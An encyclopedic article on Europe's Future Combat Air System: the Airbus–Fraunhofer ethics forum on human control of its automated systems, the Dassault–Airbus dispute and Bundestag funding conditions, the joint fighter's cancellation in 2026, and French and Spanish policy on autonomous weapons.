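# The FCAS Forum and the politics of Europe's Future Combat Air System

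## The combat aircraft programme and its German ethics forum

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a military aviation programme that France and Germany began in 2017 and Spain joined in 2019. It was meant to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter from 2040 with a network in which crewed fighters, drones and older aircraft share data during a mission. In June 2026, France and Germany gave up on jointly developing the fighter at its centre. Airbus, the lead contractor for the German share of the programme, and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute for communication and information processing, set up the FCAS Forum in 2019. This panel of engineers, officials, researchers and theologians met to discuss what such a network may do without a human decision.

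### The programme

*The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026) uses FCAS only for each country's future air force architecture, and calls the core that the three countries develop together the Next Generation Weapon System (NGWS). In everyday usage, including the forum's, FCAS refers to both.

NGWS has three main parts. The New Generation Fighter (NGF) is the crewed aircraft. Remote carriers are uncrewed aircraft that fly with it, some about the size of a missile and others large enough to carry missiles. Fichefeux, in *Future Combat Air System*, a set of slides from his time as head of the Airbus FCAS programme, assigns them to sensing, jamming, spoofing and striking. He also estimates that an A400M transport aircraft could release 40 to 50 light carriers or 8 to 12 heavy ones, which would spare the fighter's own weapon load. The combat cloud is the protected data network linking these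 aircraft. It was to merge sensor data in real time and, with the help of artificial intelligence, show the crew the situation and propose what to do next.

Dassault Aviation, which builds the Rafale, coordinated France's share of the work, Airbus coordinated Germany's, and the electronics company Indra coordinated Spain's. The French procurement agency DGA signed the main contract on behalf of all three governments. The programme had seven fields of development, called pillars, each with a lead company and main partners. The table shows the division of work that the companies announced in Airbus' *Europe's Future Combat Air System on the way to the first flight* (2022).

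| Pillar | Lead | Main partners |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation Fighter | Dassault Aviation (France) | Airbus (Germany and Spain) |
| Engine | Eumet, a joint venture of Safran (France) and MTU Aero Engines (Germany) | ITP Aero (Spain) |
| Remote carriers | Airbus (Germany) | MBDA (France), Satnus (Spain) |
| Combat cloud | Airbus (Germany) | Thales (France), Indra (Spain) |
| Simulation | Airbus, Dassault and Indra jointly | none |
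| Sensors | Indra (Spain) | Thales (France), FCMS (Germany) |
| Stealth | Airbus (Spain) | Dassault (France), Airbus (Germany) |

Airbus thus led the drones and the cloud, while Dassault led the aircraft carrying the human operator. This division matters for any rule about human control. Participants in a forum meeting in April 2021 pointed out that the AI in FCAS would be split between the aircraft, the drones and the cloud, according to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021). A requirement on that AI would have to hold across several pillars. Such questions belonged to what Archambault calls Item Zero, the common plan for objectives and for the interfaces between pillars, on which Airbus, Dassault and Indra had to agree.

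The governments meant to move all the pillars forward together, phase by phase. In Phase 1A the companies worked on a Joint Concept Study and started developing the technologies with the longest lead times. The study had to narrow ten system architectures to five and then to two or three, according to the October 2021 minutes of the FCAS Forum (2021). Phase 1B began with a €3.2 billion contract, which the DGA awarded in December 2022. It covered about three and a half years of work on the technologies and on the flight demonstrators, the aircraft that would test them in the air.

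Phase 2, which the programme never entered, was meant to get the demonstrators flying. Answering a parliamentary question in the Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Projekt Future Combat Air System* (2024), the German government named a fighter demonstrator, a larger "wingman" drone and several missile-sized drones. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Contract Award for the Next Phase of the NGWS/FCAS Project*, the full demonstration campaign would have cost about €8 billion. In the FCAS Forum's article *Ethics of defence* (November 2020), the members still expected demonstrators to be ready to fly in 2026, but two years later the companies were aiming for 2028 or 2029.

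### The founding of the forum and its mission

The forum first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, a town in Bavaria. According to the agenda in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols*, Florian Keisinger, Wolfgang Koch and Yvonne Hofstetter, a lawyer and software entrepreneur, opened the meeting by outlining the initiative. A colonel from the Defence Ministry then spoke about FCAS from the customer's point of view, and academics and a theologian followed with geopolitics, international law and ethics. Of the 21 people present, seven came from the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Office or the foreign intelligence service, the BND.

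Keisinger and Koch became the forum's conveners. Keisinger is a historian who joined Airbus in 2013 and took charge of its FCAS campaign in 2018. Koch, a physicist and professor of computer science at Bonn, is chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, where he has also led the department that works on combining data from different sensors.

The panel's sponsors announced it publicly on 14 May 2020 with an hour-long online discussion and a press release, Airbus' *Future Combat Air System* (2020). They asked the panel to define and propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for the programme. In the mission text on the forum's website, Keisinger and Koch say its purpose is to ask how Europe can develop a system that meets the military demands of the century while guaranteeing that it remains under "the full control of a responsible human operator" at all times and in any situation.

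Their answer was an engineering approach called "ethics by design". Developers would receive ethical and legal requirements alongside the technical ones, and a procedure for building them into the system.

At the October 2020 meeting, Thomas Grohs, Airbus's chief architect for FCAS, used the OODA loop to explain why full control is difficult. The loop is a military model that breaks a decision into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Software can help a pilot a great deal with the first two. For the "decide" step, Grohs told the panel, no ethical guideline yet existed on how far the system may take decisions away from the operator. He suggested that designers might build in interruption points where a decision is challenged.

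Koch went further at the same meeting. He argued that a human in the loop often has no time to react by hand to very fast weapons, so designers must work out which tasks they can justify handing to a machine, and whether it matters if the target is another machine or a person. Both talks are in the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020). They suggest that the forum still had to settle what the goal of "full control at all times" meant, including whether a pilot who merely approves what the software proposes would meet it.

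The FCAS Forum treated automation as necessary. In *Ethics of defence*, its members wrote that a European system without a high degree of automation would be ineffective and therefore pointless, and they asked how an automated decision can remain a human one. The forum's mission was to consider how to design FCAS, not whether Europe should build it.

### Members and meetings

The FCAS Forum's *Experts panel* listed 18 people in August 2026. They fall into the following groups by workplace or occupation.

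| Background | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | 3 | Bruno Fichefeux, Thomas Grohs, Florian Keisinger |
| German Defence Ministry | 2 | Markus Schetilin, Jörg Rauber |
| German Foreign Office | 1 | Isabel Sarasin |
| Technical research bodies | 3 | Wolfgang Koch (Fraunhofer FKIE), Carl Wrede (German Aerospace Center), Johannes Winter (L3S, an AI research centre) |
| Think tanks, foundations and peace research | 4 | Ulrike Franke (European Council on Foreign Relations), Christian Mölling (German Council on Foreign Relations), Christina Krause (Konrad Adenauer Foundation), Anja Dahlmann (Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy, Hamburg) |
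| Universities | 2 | Charlotte Fischer (ETH Zurich), Frank Sauer (Bundeswehr University Munich) |
| Theologians | 2 | Hartwig von Schubert, Ellen Ueberschär |
| Writers | 1 | Nora Bossong |

None of the forum's members comes from a French or Spanish institution. ETH Zurich is Swiss, the European Council on Foreign Relations works across the continent, and Airbus has plants in all three partner countries, but everyone else comes from a German body or has a German public role. No member formally represents a church, though von Schubert was a Protestant military chaplain at the Bundeswehr's staff college until October 2019. The Catholic military bishop, Franz-Josef Overbeck, spoke to the panel in October 2020 but did not become a member. A third of the members work for the contractor or for a ministry.

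The membership has changed little. Fourteen of the 18 members had already signed *Ethics of defence* in November 2020. Most of the changes since then involve officials, whose membership goes with their post. General Gerald Funke led the FCAS project at the Defence Ministry in 2020, and General Schetilin, who later held that job, replaced him on the list.

The meetings drew a wider range of people than the list suggests. The last one on record had 29 named participants, including the president of the BND, the deputy chief of the air force and Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe. The organisers also announced several members of the Bundestag as guests. The dates below come from the forum's agendas, except the date of the January 2023 workshop, which comes from the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023). The Ethical AI Demonstrator in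 the table is a software mock-up of a person working with AI target recognition.

| Date | Place | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2019 | Bad Aibling | First meeting |
| 14 May 2020 | Online | Public presentation of the panel |
| 1–2 October 2020 | Berlin | Threats in 2040; methods for building values into technology; human control |
| 30 April 2021 | Online | White paper by Airbus engineers; first sketch of the Ethical AI Demonstrator |
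| 30 September–1 October 2021 | Berlin | UN talks on autonomous weapons; demonstrator; first Spanish participant |
| 28 October 2022 | Berlin | Translating the law of war into AI; demonstrator |
| 13 January 2023 | Berlin | Workshop on applied ethics at the Evangelical Church Office |
| 31 March 2023 | Berlin | Military threats; demonstrator; an engineering standard for ethical concerns |

Keisinger and Koch had planned two meetings a year. The forum held six in three and a half years, not counting the public presentation and the workshop, and more than twelve months passed between the autumn meetings of 2021 and 2022. All six took place during Phase 1A or the first months of Phase 1B, when much of the system's design was still undecided.

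No meeting or publication of the forum after March 2023 has been found. In July 2026 its list of meetings still ended with the March 2023 session, and in May 2026 the newest item on its front page was the protocol of that session, *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System*. Neither page carried a notice of closure, and the front page still listed Keisinger and Koch as contacts. Public sources do not establish whether the forum stopped meeting or continued without publishing minutes.

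### Formal status

A contractor and a research institute convened the forum as an advisory body, and government officials took part. In English, Keisinger and Koch call it an "Expert Commission", which makes it sound as if a minister appointed it. The German name, *Arbeitsgemeinschaft Technikverantwortung*, is more modest and means roughly "working group on responsibility for technology".

Airbus gave the panel its assignment. In an interview in SLDinfo's *FCAS Expert Commission on the Responsible Use of Technologies*, Dirk Hoke, then chief executive of the company's defence division, said that Airbus, as the lead industrial partner for the German part of the project, would consider the social, ethical and legal questions. He said the panel was responsible for this work. The extent of that responsibility is less clear. The sponsors' press release asked the panel to propose limits, while Keisinger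 and Koch wrote that it should also ensure their technical implementation. That was a much larger promise, since the panel had no authority over any engineer outside Airbus and Fraunhofer. In April 2021, a year and a half after the first meeting, members were still discussing what their "work assignment" was.

No public document shows that the forum had a formal place in the programme's three-nation organisation. The industrial structure that Airbus and its partners announced in December 2022 covers the seven pillars, the overall coordination of NGWS and a common digital working environment, but includes no body for ethics. For the governments, a Combined Project Team dealt with the contractors. The three states signed an implementation agreement in the summer of 2021, and the heads of their air forces approved the first common operational requirements. The German government told the Bundestag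 that the partner nations also wrote the requirements documents for NGWS jointly. None of these steps included a review by the forum.

At their October 2021 meeting, the forum's participants heard about the agreement and the requirements in a programme update. They also discussed "ethics by design" as a method that developers could later integrate into the FCAS design process, which implies that it was not yet part of that process.

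The forum did have access to people in the programme. Fichefeux and Grohs ran the programme and its technical architecture at Airbus, and the Defence Ministry's project leader usually attended. Any of them could take a proposal to the programme if they chose to.

Airbus called the panel "independent" in the launch release. The release's only explanation of the word is that members work free of charge and are "solely committed to their conscience". This amounts to a claim that nobody pays the individual members for the work or tells them what to think. That may well be accurate for a peace researcher or a novelist, but it is harder to apply to the head of the Airbus FCAS programme or to a general who sits on the panel because of his post.

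Keisinger and Koch trace the idea for the forum to the time when Airbus and Fraunhofer began working together on the technological foundations of FCAS, so Fraunhofer was not an outsider either. The chief executive of Airbus's defence division opened or welcomed participants to four of the six working meetings. Neither the press release nor the mission text specifies who chooses the members, who pays for the meetings or whether Airbus must reply to a recommendation.

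The panel's main safeguard was to publish its agendas, participants' names and minutes online. Anyone can check who attended, although the minutes often leave out who said what.

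## Who controlled the programme

The forum could only advise. FCAS moved forward when Dassault and Airbus agreed on who would lead the work, and when the Bundestag released Germany's share of the money. On paper, the companies were to decide jointly, and the three governments were to settle any dispute the companies could not, under rules that the German aerospace association BDLI set out in 2021. The conservative CDU/CSU group, then in opposition, cited these rules in December 2022 in the Bundestag paper *Einigung in den Verhandlungen zu FCAS*, a long list of questions to the German government. By then, the quarrel between Dassault and Airbus had delayed the programme for more than a year.

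### How the Bundestag releases money

The German Defence Ministry needs the approval of the Bundestag's Budget Committee before it signs a contract worth more than €25 million. It sends the committee a "25-million-euro submission" for each one. In 2020 the committee approved 35 of them, worth €27.3 billion in total, according to the ministry's armaments report, BMVg (2021).

The committee can attach a budget condition (*Maßgabebeschluss*) to its approval. In a paper on army radios, for example, the Bundestag committee first states that the forces need a modern radio system that works with those of NATO partners. It then calls on the government to make sure, before signing the framework contract, that it has lawfully ended a competition still under way and that no claims for damages will follow. The paper also refers to a condition from 2017, so a condition can still affect a project years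 later.

Most of this concerns contracts and legal risk, but the procedure also allows demands about the weapon itself. The committee could have made FCAS funding conditional on a rule on human control.

### The committee's decisions on FCAS

On 12 February 2020 the committee released more money for the project and required FCAS to advance in step with the Main Ground Combat System (MGCS), a Franco-German project for a new tank. Because Germany leads MGCS and France led FCAS, the condition was probably meant to protect Germany from paying for the aircraft while the tank fell behind.

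The committee made its largest decision on 23 June 2021, when it approved Phases 1B and 2. These were to cost Germany almost €4.5 billion up to 2027, according to a government document described by AFP (via SpaceWar). The submission was confidential, but IMI (2021), a German research group critical of the military, passed on a partial breakdown from Defense News: €3.3 billion for research in the seven pillars and a first demonstrator, and €450 million for things the government would supply itself, such as engines and airfield time. Some of the rest may be for additional national work, which an industry source mentioned to SLDinfo. The government document and the breakdown both suggest that the €4.5 billion was Germany's cost alone, although SLDinfo treated it as a budget for all three countries.

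The approval came with budget condition 19(8)8832. A search for its full text turned up only second-hand accounts, which contain the following demands.

| Demand in June 2021 | Account |
|---|---|
| The government must ask the committee for consent before starting Phase 2 | CDU/CSU questions in the Bundestag; SLDinfo describes a review of the industrial proposals at the same point |
| Germany must get a second flight demonstrator | CDU/CSU questions in the Bundestag |
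| Germany must keep the intellectual property in its key technologies | SLDinfo |
| FCAS and the tank project must advance in parallel | SLDinfo, which names NGWS where it must mean MGCS |
| The companies must agree faster on the structure of the programme | SLDinfo |

None of these demands concerns autonomy, artificial intelligence or ethics. The full text may contain others, but the person close to the German side who listed the demands for SLDinfo mentioned none about ethics.

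The CDU/CSU asked who would own the second demonstrator, who would hold the rights to its technology, and whether Germany could certify, modify and operate it. Besides bringing prestige, an aircraft that Germany controlled in this way would have let German engineers test changes without going through Dassault.

On 10 November 2022 the committee confirmed that all the conditions it had set since February 2020 still applied. Any future money would require a timetable parallel to the tank's, along with a fair split of costs and work and an appropriate share of the technology "on an equal footing". The governing parties, the SPD, Greens and FDP, thought the programme met neither demand.

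However, the committee had already given up much of its influence over Phase 1B by approving the money in June 2021. At that point it had the agreement between the three states but no finished contract with the companies, and Phase 1A had not yet ended. The Bundestag received the final contract almost eighteen months later, on 9 December 2022. The committee's approval allowed the government to pay for the next phase but could not force Dassault and Airbus to sign.

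The committee had more power over Phase 2, because the government needed fresh consent for it. The government confirmed this to the Bundestag in July 2024 and reported that the partner nations were working on criteria for deciding in mid-2025 whether to continue. The criteria covered performance, potential for innovation, governance and ambition. A rule on human control could have come under one of these broad criteria, but the government did not mention such a rule. The programme never reached Phase 2, so the committee never used its strongest condition.

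### The dispute between Dassault and Airbus

Both companies accepted that Dassault would lead the fighter. They disagreed about what a leader may decide.

Dassault argues that a company responsible for a combat aircraft needs the authority to settle its design and choose who builds what. The programme's rules made Dassault the leader on the fighter but limited that authority. In July 2024 the German government told the Bundestag that work shares in every field of technology were equal among the three countries, in line with what each paid. Because Airbus represented both Germany and Spain on the fighter, it held about two-thirds of the work on an aircraft that Dassault was leading.

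The partners had also agreed on two principles for sharing work that could conflict. "Best athlete" meant that the most capable company should get each task, and "geo-return" meant that each country's money should go back to its own industry. As the builder of the Rafale, Dassault could claim many of the fighter's hardest tasks on the basis of competence. Airbus could reply that Germany and Spain were paying for two-thirds of the work and should receive two-thirds of it. By the end of 2025, Dassault wanted a share of 80 per cent, according to a dpa report, *Entscheidung über Luftkampfsystem FCAS erneut vertagt*. This was incompatible with equal shares for three countries.

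Airbus objected to becoming a subcontractor. According to press reports that the CDU/CSU cited in 2022, it did not want to supply Dassault with parts for flight control and stealth without a role in developing them. The reasoning is that a company that only makes components to another firm's design eventually loses the ability to design its own fighter. In a white paper, the German metalworkers' union IG Metall accused Dassault of having claimed sole control of the fighter for almost a year and called this a demand for "industrial self-abandonment". The union was defending its members' jobs, so its paper is better evidence of what German industry feared than of what Dassault proposed.

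Each side had a reasonable case. A fighter's shape, engine, flight controls and weapons bay all affect one another, so a lead company that must negotiate every change will be slow. Germany had little reason to pay for a third of an aircraft if the project left its industry less able to build one. The companies were arguing about who could overrule whom, so more money would not have settled the dispute.

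#### Intellectual property

A quarrel over intellectual property worsened the dispute over control. SLDinfo reported in 2021 that Dassault was willing to share technology developed within the new programme but resisted Airbus's calls to share know-how from earlier ones. For Germany, the rights would determine whether its industry could maintain the aircraft or fit new weapons and electronics. In June 2022 the governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate in developing the contested technologies, including flight control, avionics and stealth, so that each country could use the system independently.

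A German rule on human control would have depended on the same rights. If German engineers could not open the fighter's mission software, they could not check or change how it prepared an attack.

The companies reached a settlement in late 2022, after politicians had stepped in. Chancellor Olaf Scholz met President Emmanuel Macron in Paris on 26 October, and the press reported that Wolfgang Schmidt, the head of Scholz's office, stayed behind to negotiate. On 25 November the French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, confirmed that the companies had a deal. Dassault denied it, then confirmed about a week later that it had agreed. According to the CDU/CSU's summary in the Bundestag paper, Dassault would reportedly share ownership of components that it developed with Airbus, but not of the technology it brought into the project.

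The settlement made the Phase 1B contract possible. It protected Dassault's existing know-how, but the public reports left open how the companies would divide the work on flight control and stealth. A French company had been able to contradict a French prime minister after she announced an agreement. The governments therefore had less authority over final decisions in practice than the rules gave them. By August 2025 there were again "heavy disagreements about the allocation of work" (Archambault 2025, *How FCAS Can Move Forward*).

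#### A carrier aircraft for France

France also wanted the fighter to carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier, while Germany wanted longer range to defend its own territory and its allies. Germany did not need the new fighter for a nuclear role because it had already chosen the American F-35A for its part in NATO's nuclear deterrence. In *Perspektiven und Zukunft des Future Combat Air System*, Zerbin and Nolte (2026), both Bundestag members for the far-right AfD, rely on press reports to call the French requirement central to the failure.

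These needs are hard to meet in one design. A carrier aircraft has to be compact and strong enough for short, hard landings, while long range calls for more fuel and usually a larger airframe. France would also have found it difficult to let a partner veto changes to an aircraft that carried its nuclear weapons, which may help explain why the French side wanted a strong leader.

Some evidence suggests that the differing requirements were not the decisive cause. In 2024, two years before the end, the German government stated that the drafts for the fighter took the three users' requirements into account equally. This shows that the government did not publicly regard the differences as fatal at that point, though it does not prove that one design could have met all the requirements.

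#### Spain and Indra

Spain was an equal partner in the work, but its interests were split between two companies. Indra worked mainly on the electronics and the network, while Airbus's Spanish operations were responsible for the country's work on the fighter and on stealth. If Dassault had taken a larger role on the airframe, Spain would therefore have lost work mainly at Airbus.

Indra was still part of the dispute. At the end of 2025, dpa reported that the shares of Indra, Dassault and Airbus Germany were holding up an agreement. But the arguments that decided the fighter's fate were between Paris and Berlin.

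### The end of the joint fighter

For almost a year, the governments set deadlines for a decision on FCAS and missed them. In 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz postponed the decision shortly before a meeting of the French and German cabinets and set the end of the year as the new target. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius promised in November that a decision would come by then, whatever the outcome. On 30 December a government spokesman told dpa that there was still no decision (*Entscheidung über Luftkampfsystem FCAS erneut verschoben*, 2025). The spokesman blamed a full Franco-German agenda in foreign and security policy and gave no new date.

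Volker Mayer-Lay, a member of the Bundestag, called for a controlled exit and warned that German industry would not survive another delay. Militarnyi's *Bundestag Defense Committee Demands Germany's Withdrawal* attributes the demand to the whole defence committee in its headline but quotes only Mayer-Lay. In April 2026 the Green member Jeanne Dillschneider complained that the Defence Ministry was giving inadequate answers about the programme, according to Table.Media's *German Green Party lawmaker criticizes lack of transparency at the Defense Ministry* (2026). Observers expected a decision at the EU summit in Cyprus in late April, but that meeting also ended without one, according to the left-wing daily junge Welt.

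The cancellation of the joint fighter became public on 8 June 2026. German government sources told AFP that Merz and Macron had both concluded that the companies could not agree on building the aircraft, and that Merz had therefore suggested to Macron that they stop pursuing it. In this account, printed by junge Welt, the decision lay with the two leaders, and Spain did not feature. In a statement quoted by EurAsian Times (2026), Merz said the cancellation "clears a long-standing obstacle" and would let industry explore other ways of developing a fighter.

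Franziska Brantner, the leader of the Greens, rejected the idea that the companies were to blame. According to junge Welt, she told Handelsblatt that the Merz government had not shown enough leadership. As an opposition leader, she had an interest in saying so, but the programme's rules support part of her criticism, because they gave the governments the final decision when the companies could not agree. The fighter stalled because the companies quarrelled, but it was cancelled partly because Berlin and Paris failed to impose a settlement that both could accept.

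### What remains, and the search for a successor

The German government separated the fighter from the rest of FCAS. Its officials called the network the "actual core" of the programme and promised to continue it as a European "system of systems". Further steps were to follow at a Franco-German ministerial council later in June, but it is unclear what the council agreed.

The AfD asked the government in July which parts of the programme would continue, with which countries and on what timetable. It also asked whether a project called Combat Fighter System Nucleus would become part of FCAS or replace it. The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung sieht keine Fähigkeitslücke bei FCAS* (2026), a notice of 15 September, summarises what appears to be the government's reply. According to the notice, the NGWS contract was running out and the government was negotiating an early end to the part covering the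 fighter.

The combat cloud therefore survived as a political commitment, but the contract that had paid for its joint development was ending. If the partners want to develop it further, they will need new contracts, and the Budget Committee will have to approve the German share again, which gives it another chance to set conditions, including for the cloud's software.

Germany still wants a crewed aircraft. At the Berlin air show in June, the air force chief, Holger Neumann, said any new option must be able to connect with a combat cloud (Breaking Defense, 2026). Pistorius named three main options for filling the gap after 2040 (Jennings, 2026).

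German industry moved quickly, and on 11 June eight defence and aerospace companies announced an alliance called Team Gen 6. They argued that a sixth-generation fighter needed a new, more efficient industrial organisation. Spanish companies offered their services the same day, according to Agence Europe's *European companies position themselves for future European combat aircraft*. Sprothen (2026) reported in *Bundesregierung sucht nach Aus von FCAS Kampfjet-Alternative* that the German alliance wanted Airbus to lead the new aircraft. Pistorius later ruled out a purely German fighter because he thought German industry could not manage such a project alone.

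That left two main options. In October, Politico reported on an internal Defence Ministry paper that recommended building the aircraft with Sweden and Spain. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) sets out the ministry paper's reasoning: the three countries have similar military requirements, Airbus and the Swedish manufacturer Saab could form a joint venture, and Saab's existing Gripen E could serve until the new aircraft was ready. The ministry paper was not a government decision, and Linnemann raises the possibility that someone leaked it to strengthen Germany's position in other talks. Sweden had made no firm commitment, and there was no guarantee that Airbus and Saab would share the leadership better than Airbus and Dassault had.

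The other route is the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the fighter project of Britain, Italy and Japan. It already has a structure and a design under development. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised German participation with Merz on 8 October, and the two governments agreed that officials would hold talks. In November, however, the Financial Times reported that Italy's defence minister opposed an equal role for Germany and preferred observer status. According to Linnemann's *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (2026), the Italian government denied this and described observer status as a first step towards full membership.

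Observers have no role in designing or developing the GCAP aircraft. Belgium had held a similar status in FCAS since June 2024, and the German government told the Bundestag at the time that this did not change how work or costs were divided. If Germany joined GCAP as an observer, it could not make human control a design requirement for the aircraft. It would have more say in a project with Sweden and Spain, but the partners would have to set up government structures and start development from scratch.

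In early November Pistorius announced that he would choose a direction by the end of March 2027. GCAP is due to enter service in 2035, while Linnemann expects a new German or German-Swedish aircraft only in the early 2040s.

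## Whether France and Spain joined the ethics work

Any limit on what FCAS may do without a human decision needed support from France and Spain as well as Germany. The forum set out to recruit French and Spanish participants, but its minutes from 2021 to 2023 name only one, a Spanish colonel. Both countries worked on the ethics of autonomous weapons almost entirely outside the forum. France had meanwhile created its own defence ethics committee, and Spain later adopted principles for military AI. By 2022 all three governments supported the same proposal on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

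| Country | Participation in the forum | National body or policy | Joint position with Germany at the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | None in the minutes | Defence Ethics Committee, since 2020 | Since 2021 |
| Spain | One officer, October 2021 | Defence Ministry AI strategy, since 2023 | Since 2022 |

### The search for French and Spanish participants

The forum's two goals for 2021 were to work towards "ethics by design" and to include French and Spanish stakeholders. According to its April minutes, the organisers decided after internal discussion that these stakeholders should first attend at the October meeting in Berlin rather than at a virtual one. By October the panel had met three times without them.

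On 1 October 2021 Keisinger and Koch welcomed Colonel Luis Vilar as "a first Spanish participant". The FCAS Forum's minutes of that day do not give his post, but they include several remarks about Spain, presumably his. According to these, Spain was very interested in the ethics of target recognition, the subject of the demonstrator, and intended to "continue and increase its share" in the forum's discussions. It wanted to involve representatives of society as well as officials.

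No French participant appears in these minutes. An unnamed speaker at the Berlin meeting said that France had "its own procedures and formats" for the subject and hoped that the two discussions would converge. No French official is on record as giving the same reason, and it is unclear whether the organisers invited anyone from Paris.

At the end of the October meeting, participants listed further "Europeanization" of the group among the next steps. They also suggested bringing in new people from "the Berlin scene", because Germany was about to get a new government.

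The next meeting took place a year later. The FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) notes the importance of Franco-German cooperation after Russia's attack on Ukraine, and at the March 2023 meeting participants stressed cooperation among all three countries. Neither set of minutes names a French or Spanish participant, but both omit most speakers' names, so Vilar or a colleague may have attended again. But he was not among the forum's 18 members in August 2026, and there is no public sign that Spain took the larger role it had announced.

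Airbus presented the forum's work in France in June 2021, when Carron (2021) gave a talk titled *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* at a French AI association event on defence. The talk explained the Airbus engineers' white paper on AI in FCAS, but it does not show that the French took part in the forum. Carron spoke for Airbus about an Airbus paper, and his slides introduced the forum as "the German Multi-Stakeholder forum driven by Airbus and Fraunhofer". The talk ended with questions, so French researchers may have commented on the paper, but the forum's later minutes do not mention any such comments.

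### France's Defence Ethics Committee

The French "procedures" probably included the Defence Ethics Committee, which the armed forces minister set up in January 2020. The minister nominates all 18 members, according to the committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021). They included a former chief of the defence staff, serving officers, a historian, a neurologist, the president of a bank and an ethics adviser from the procurement agency DGA. None of them worked for an arms manufacturer, whereas three of the forum's members come from Airbus. The French committee also had a clearer route to the government, because it reports directly to the minister, as one of its members explained in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

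On the day the committee began its work, the minister asked it for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. The committee delivered the opinion on 29 April 2021, one day before the forum met online to discuss the Airbus white paper. The opinion centres on a distinction between two kinds of weapon.

A fully autonomous lethal weapon can change its own operating rules, particularly those for engaging targets, and go beyond the limits people set for it. It can act without a human command assessing the situation. The committee wanted France to refuse to use, manufacture or export such weapons. It argued that they would break the chain of command, offer no assurance that they would comply with the law of war, and contradict the ethics of the French military.

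Commanders can hand over critical tasks to a partially autonomous lethal weapon, including identifying and engaging a target, but only after assessing the situation and within limits of time and space. The weapon must have safeguards that prevent commanders from giving up their duty to assess the situation and report on it. The committee considered these weapons acceptable under conditions covering command, risk control, legal compliance, training and the reliability of the technology.

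Under this distinction, a person does not necessarily have to approve each shot. Suppose a commander sends a remote carrier to destroy air defence vehicles in a certain area within 20 minutes, and enemy jamming then cuts the data link. If the drone finds and attacks a vehicle within those limits, it could still count as partially autonomous. It would be much harder to call this full human control at all times, which is the forum's stated goal. The French committee's standard was more permissive than the forum's mission text, but also more precise.

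The boundary between the two categories is open to dispute. In a 2020 report that the committee cites, two members of the French parliament defined lethal autonomous weapons as those that choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The drone in the example could meet that definition. The committee conceded that commanders might, in exceptional cases, gain an advantage by letting a weapon override its specifications, so it wanted the boundary to depend on technical and organisational safeguards as well as on proper use.

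Several of the opinion's 25 guidelines would have suited FCAS, although none of them names the programme:

- A partially autonomous weapon should not give another one a mission outside the original framework unless the chain of command approves it first. This would apply to a group of remote carriers that divide up targets among themselves.
- Analysis of the risks of autonomy should begin when the military first specifies its requirements. This resembles "ethics by design", but the committee addressed it to the state, which writes the requirements.
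- France should keep national control over the technology in a weapon's critical functions. In a programme where Airbus in Germany led the combat cloud and the remote carriers, this could have caused another dispute over access to software.

The two bodies studied slightly different problems. The Defence Ethics Committee excluded systems that only support a human decision, such as software that helps to identify targets. The Ethical AI Demonstrator showed this kind of software. A joint discussion could have been useful, since FCAS would have combined decision support in the cockpit with some autonomy in the drones.

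The committee returned to the subject in the French defence ministry's *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), which deals with AI in the armed forces generally. It called for clear definitions of the responsibilities of commanders, manufacturers, programmers and the people who label training data. It also wanted commanders to be able to adjust the level of automation to the circumstances. France was still producing guidance nearly two years after the forum's last known meeting.

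### Spain's policy on military AI

In October 2021 the forum heard that Spain was having similar discussions but had not yet formalised them. It did so in 2023, when the Defence Ministry adopted a strategy as Resolution 11197/2023. Spain's *La inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar* (2025), a submission to the UN, describes the strategy, which has seven principles: legality, human responsibility, traceability, reliability, governability, reduction of bias, and privacy. "Governability" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

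In the submission, Spain also promises not to delegate the final decision to machines and to test AI outside its training environment. In April 2025 the ministry was still working on a guide to good practice, detailed rules and ways to ensure effective human control over critical decisions.

Spain has since hosted an international summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña in February 2026. In a speech there, printed in Revista Española de Defensa's *Inteligencia artificial al servicio de la paz* (2026), the chief of the defence staff, Teodoro López Calderón, called "human in the loop" a legal and moral requirement that the Spanish forces could not give up. He did not explain whether a person must approve every attack or only set the limits of a mission.

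Vilar's visit to Berlin may have encouraged this work, but no document shows that it did. Spain says it aligned its principles with NATO's 2021 AI strategy, and six of the seven closely match NATO's list. Spain added the seventh, privacy. Spain's submission describes a ministry policy for all uses of AI, from logistics to combat, and does not mention a standing ethics panel like the French one.

These are all government arrangements, so they do not show whether Dassault, Thales or Indra examined the ethics of their own share of FCAS. The companies could have done so without telling the public or the forum.

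### A common position at the United Nations

The three governments came closest to a joint policy in Geneva, where parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. According to the forum's minutes, a Franco-German proposal for these talks dates from June 2021. The UN published it on 27 September as *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021).

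The proposal has two tiers. States would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human chain of command and control". They would allow other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, but regulate them. People would have to define each mission, including the types of target and the limits in time and space, and approve any substantial change to it. Developers, commanders and operators would need to understand a weapon well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. Operators would also need a way to deactivate the weapon, "unless technically not feasible", an exception that could matter a great deal for a drone that has lost its data link.

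The French committee influenced its government's policy. In France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), which the UN published on the same day, the French government said that its national guidance built on the committee's opinion. The French paper used the committee's terms "fully" and "partially" autonomous. The joint paper used "lethal weapons systems featuring autonomy" instead of the second term, so Germany shared the two-tier structure but did not adopt all of the French vocabulary.

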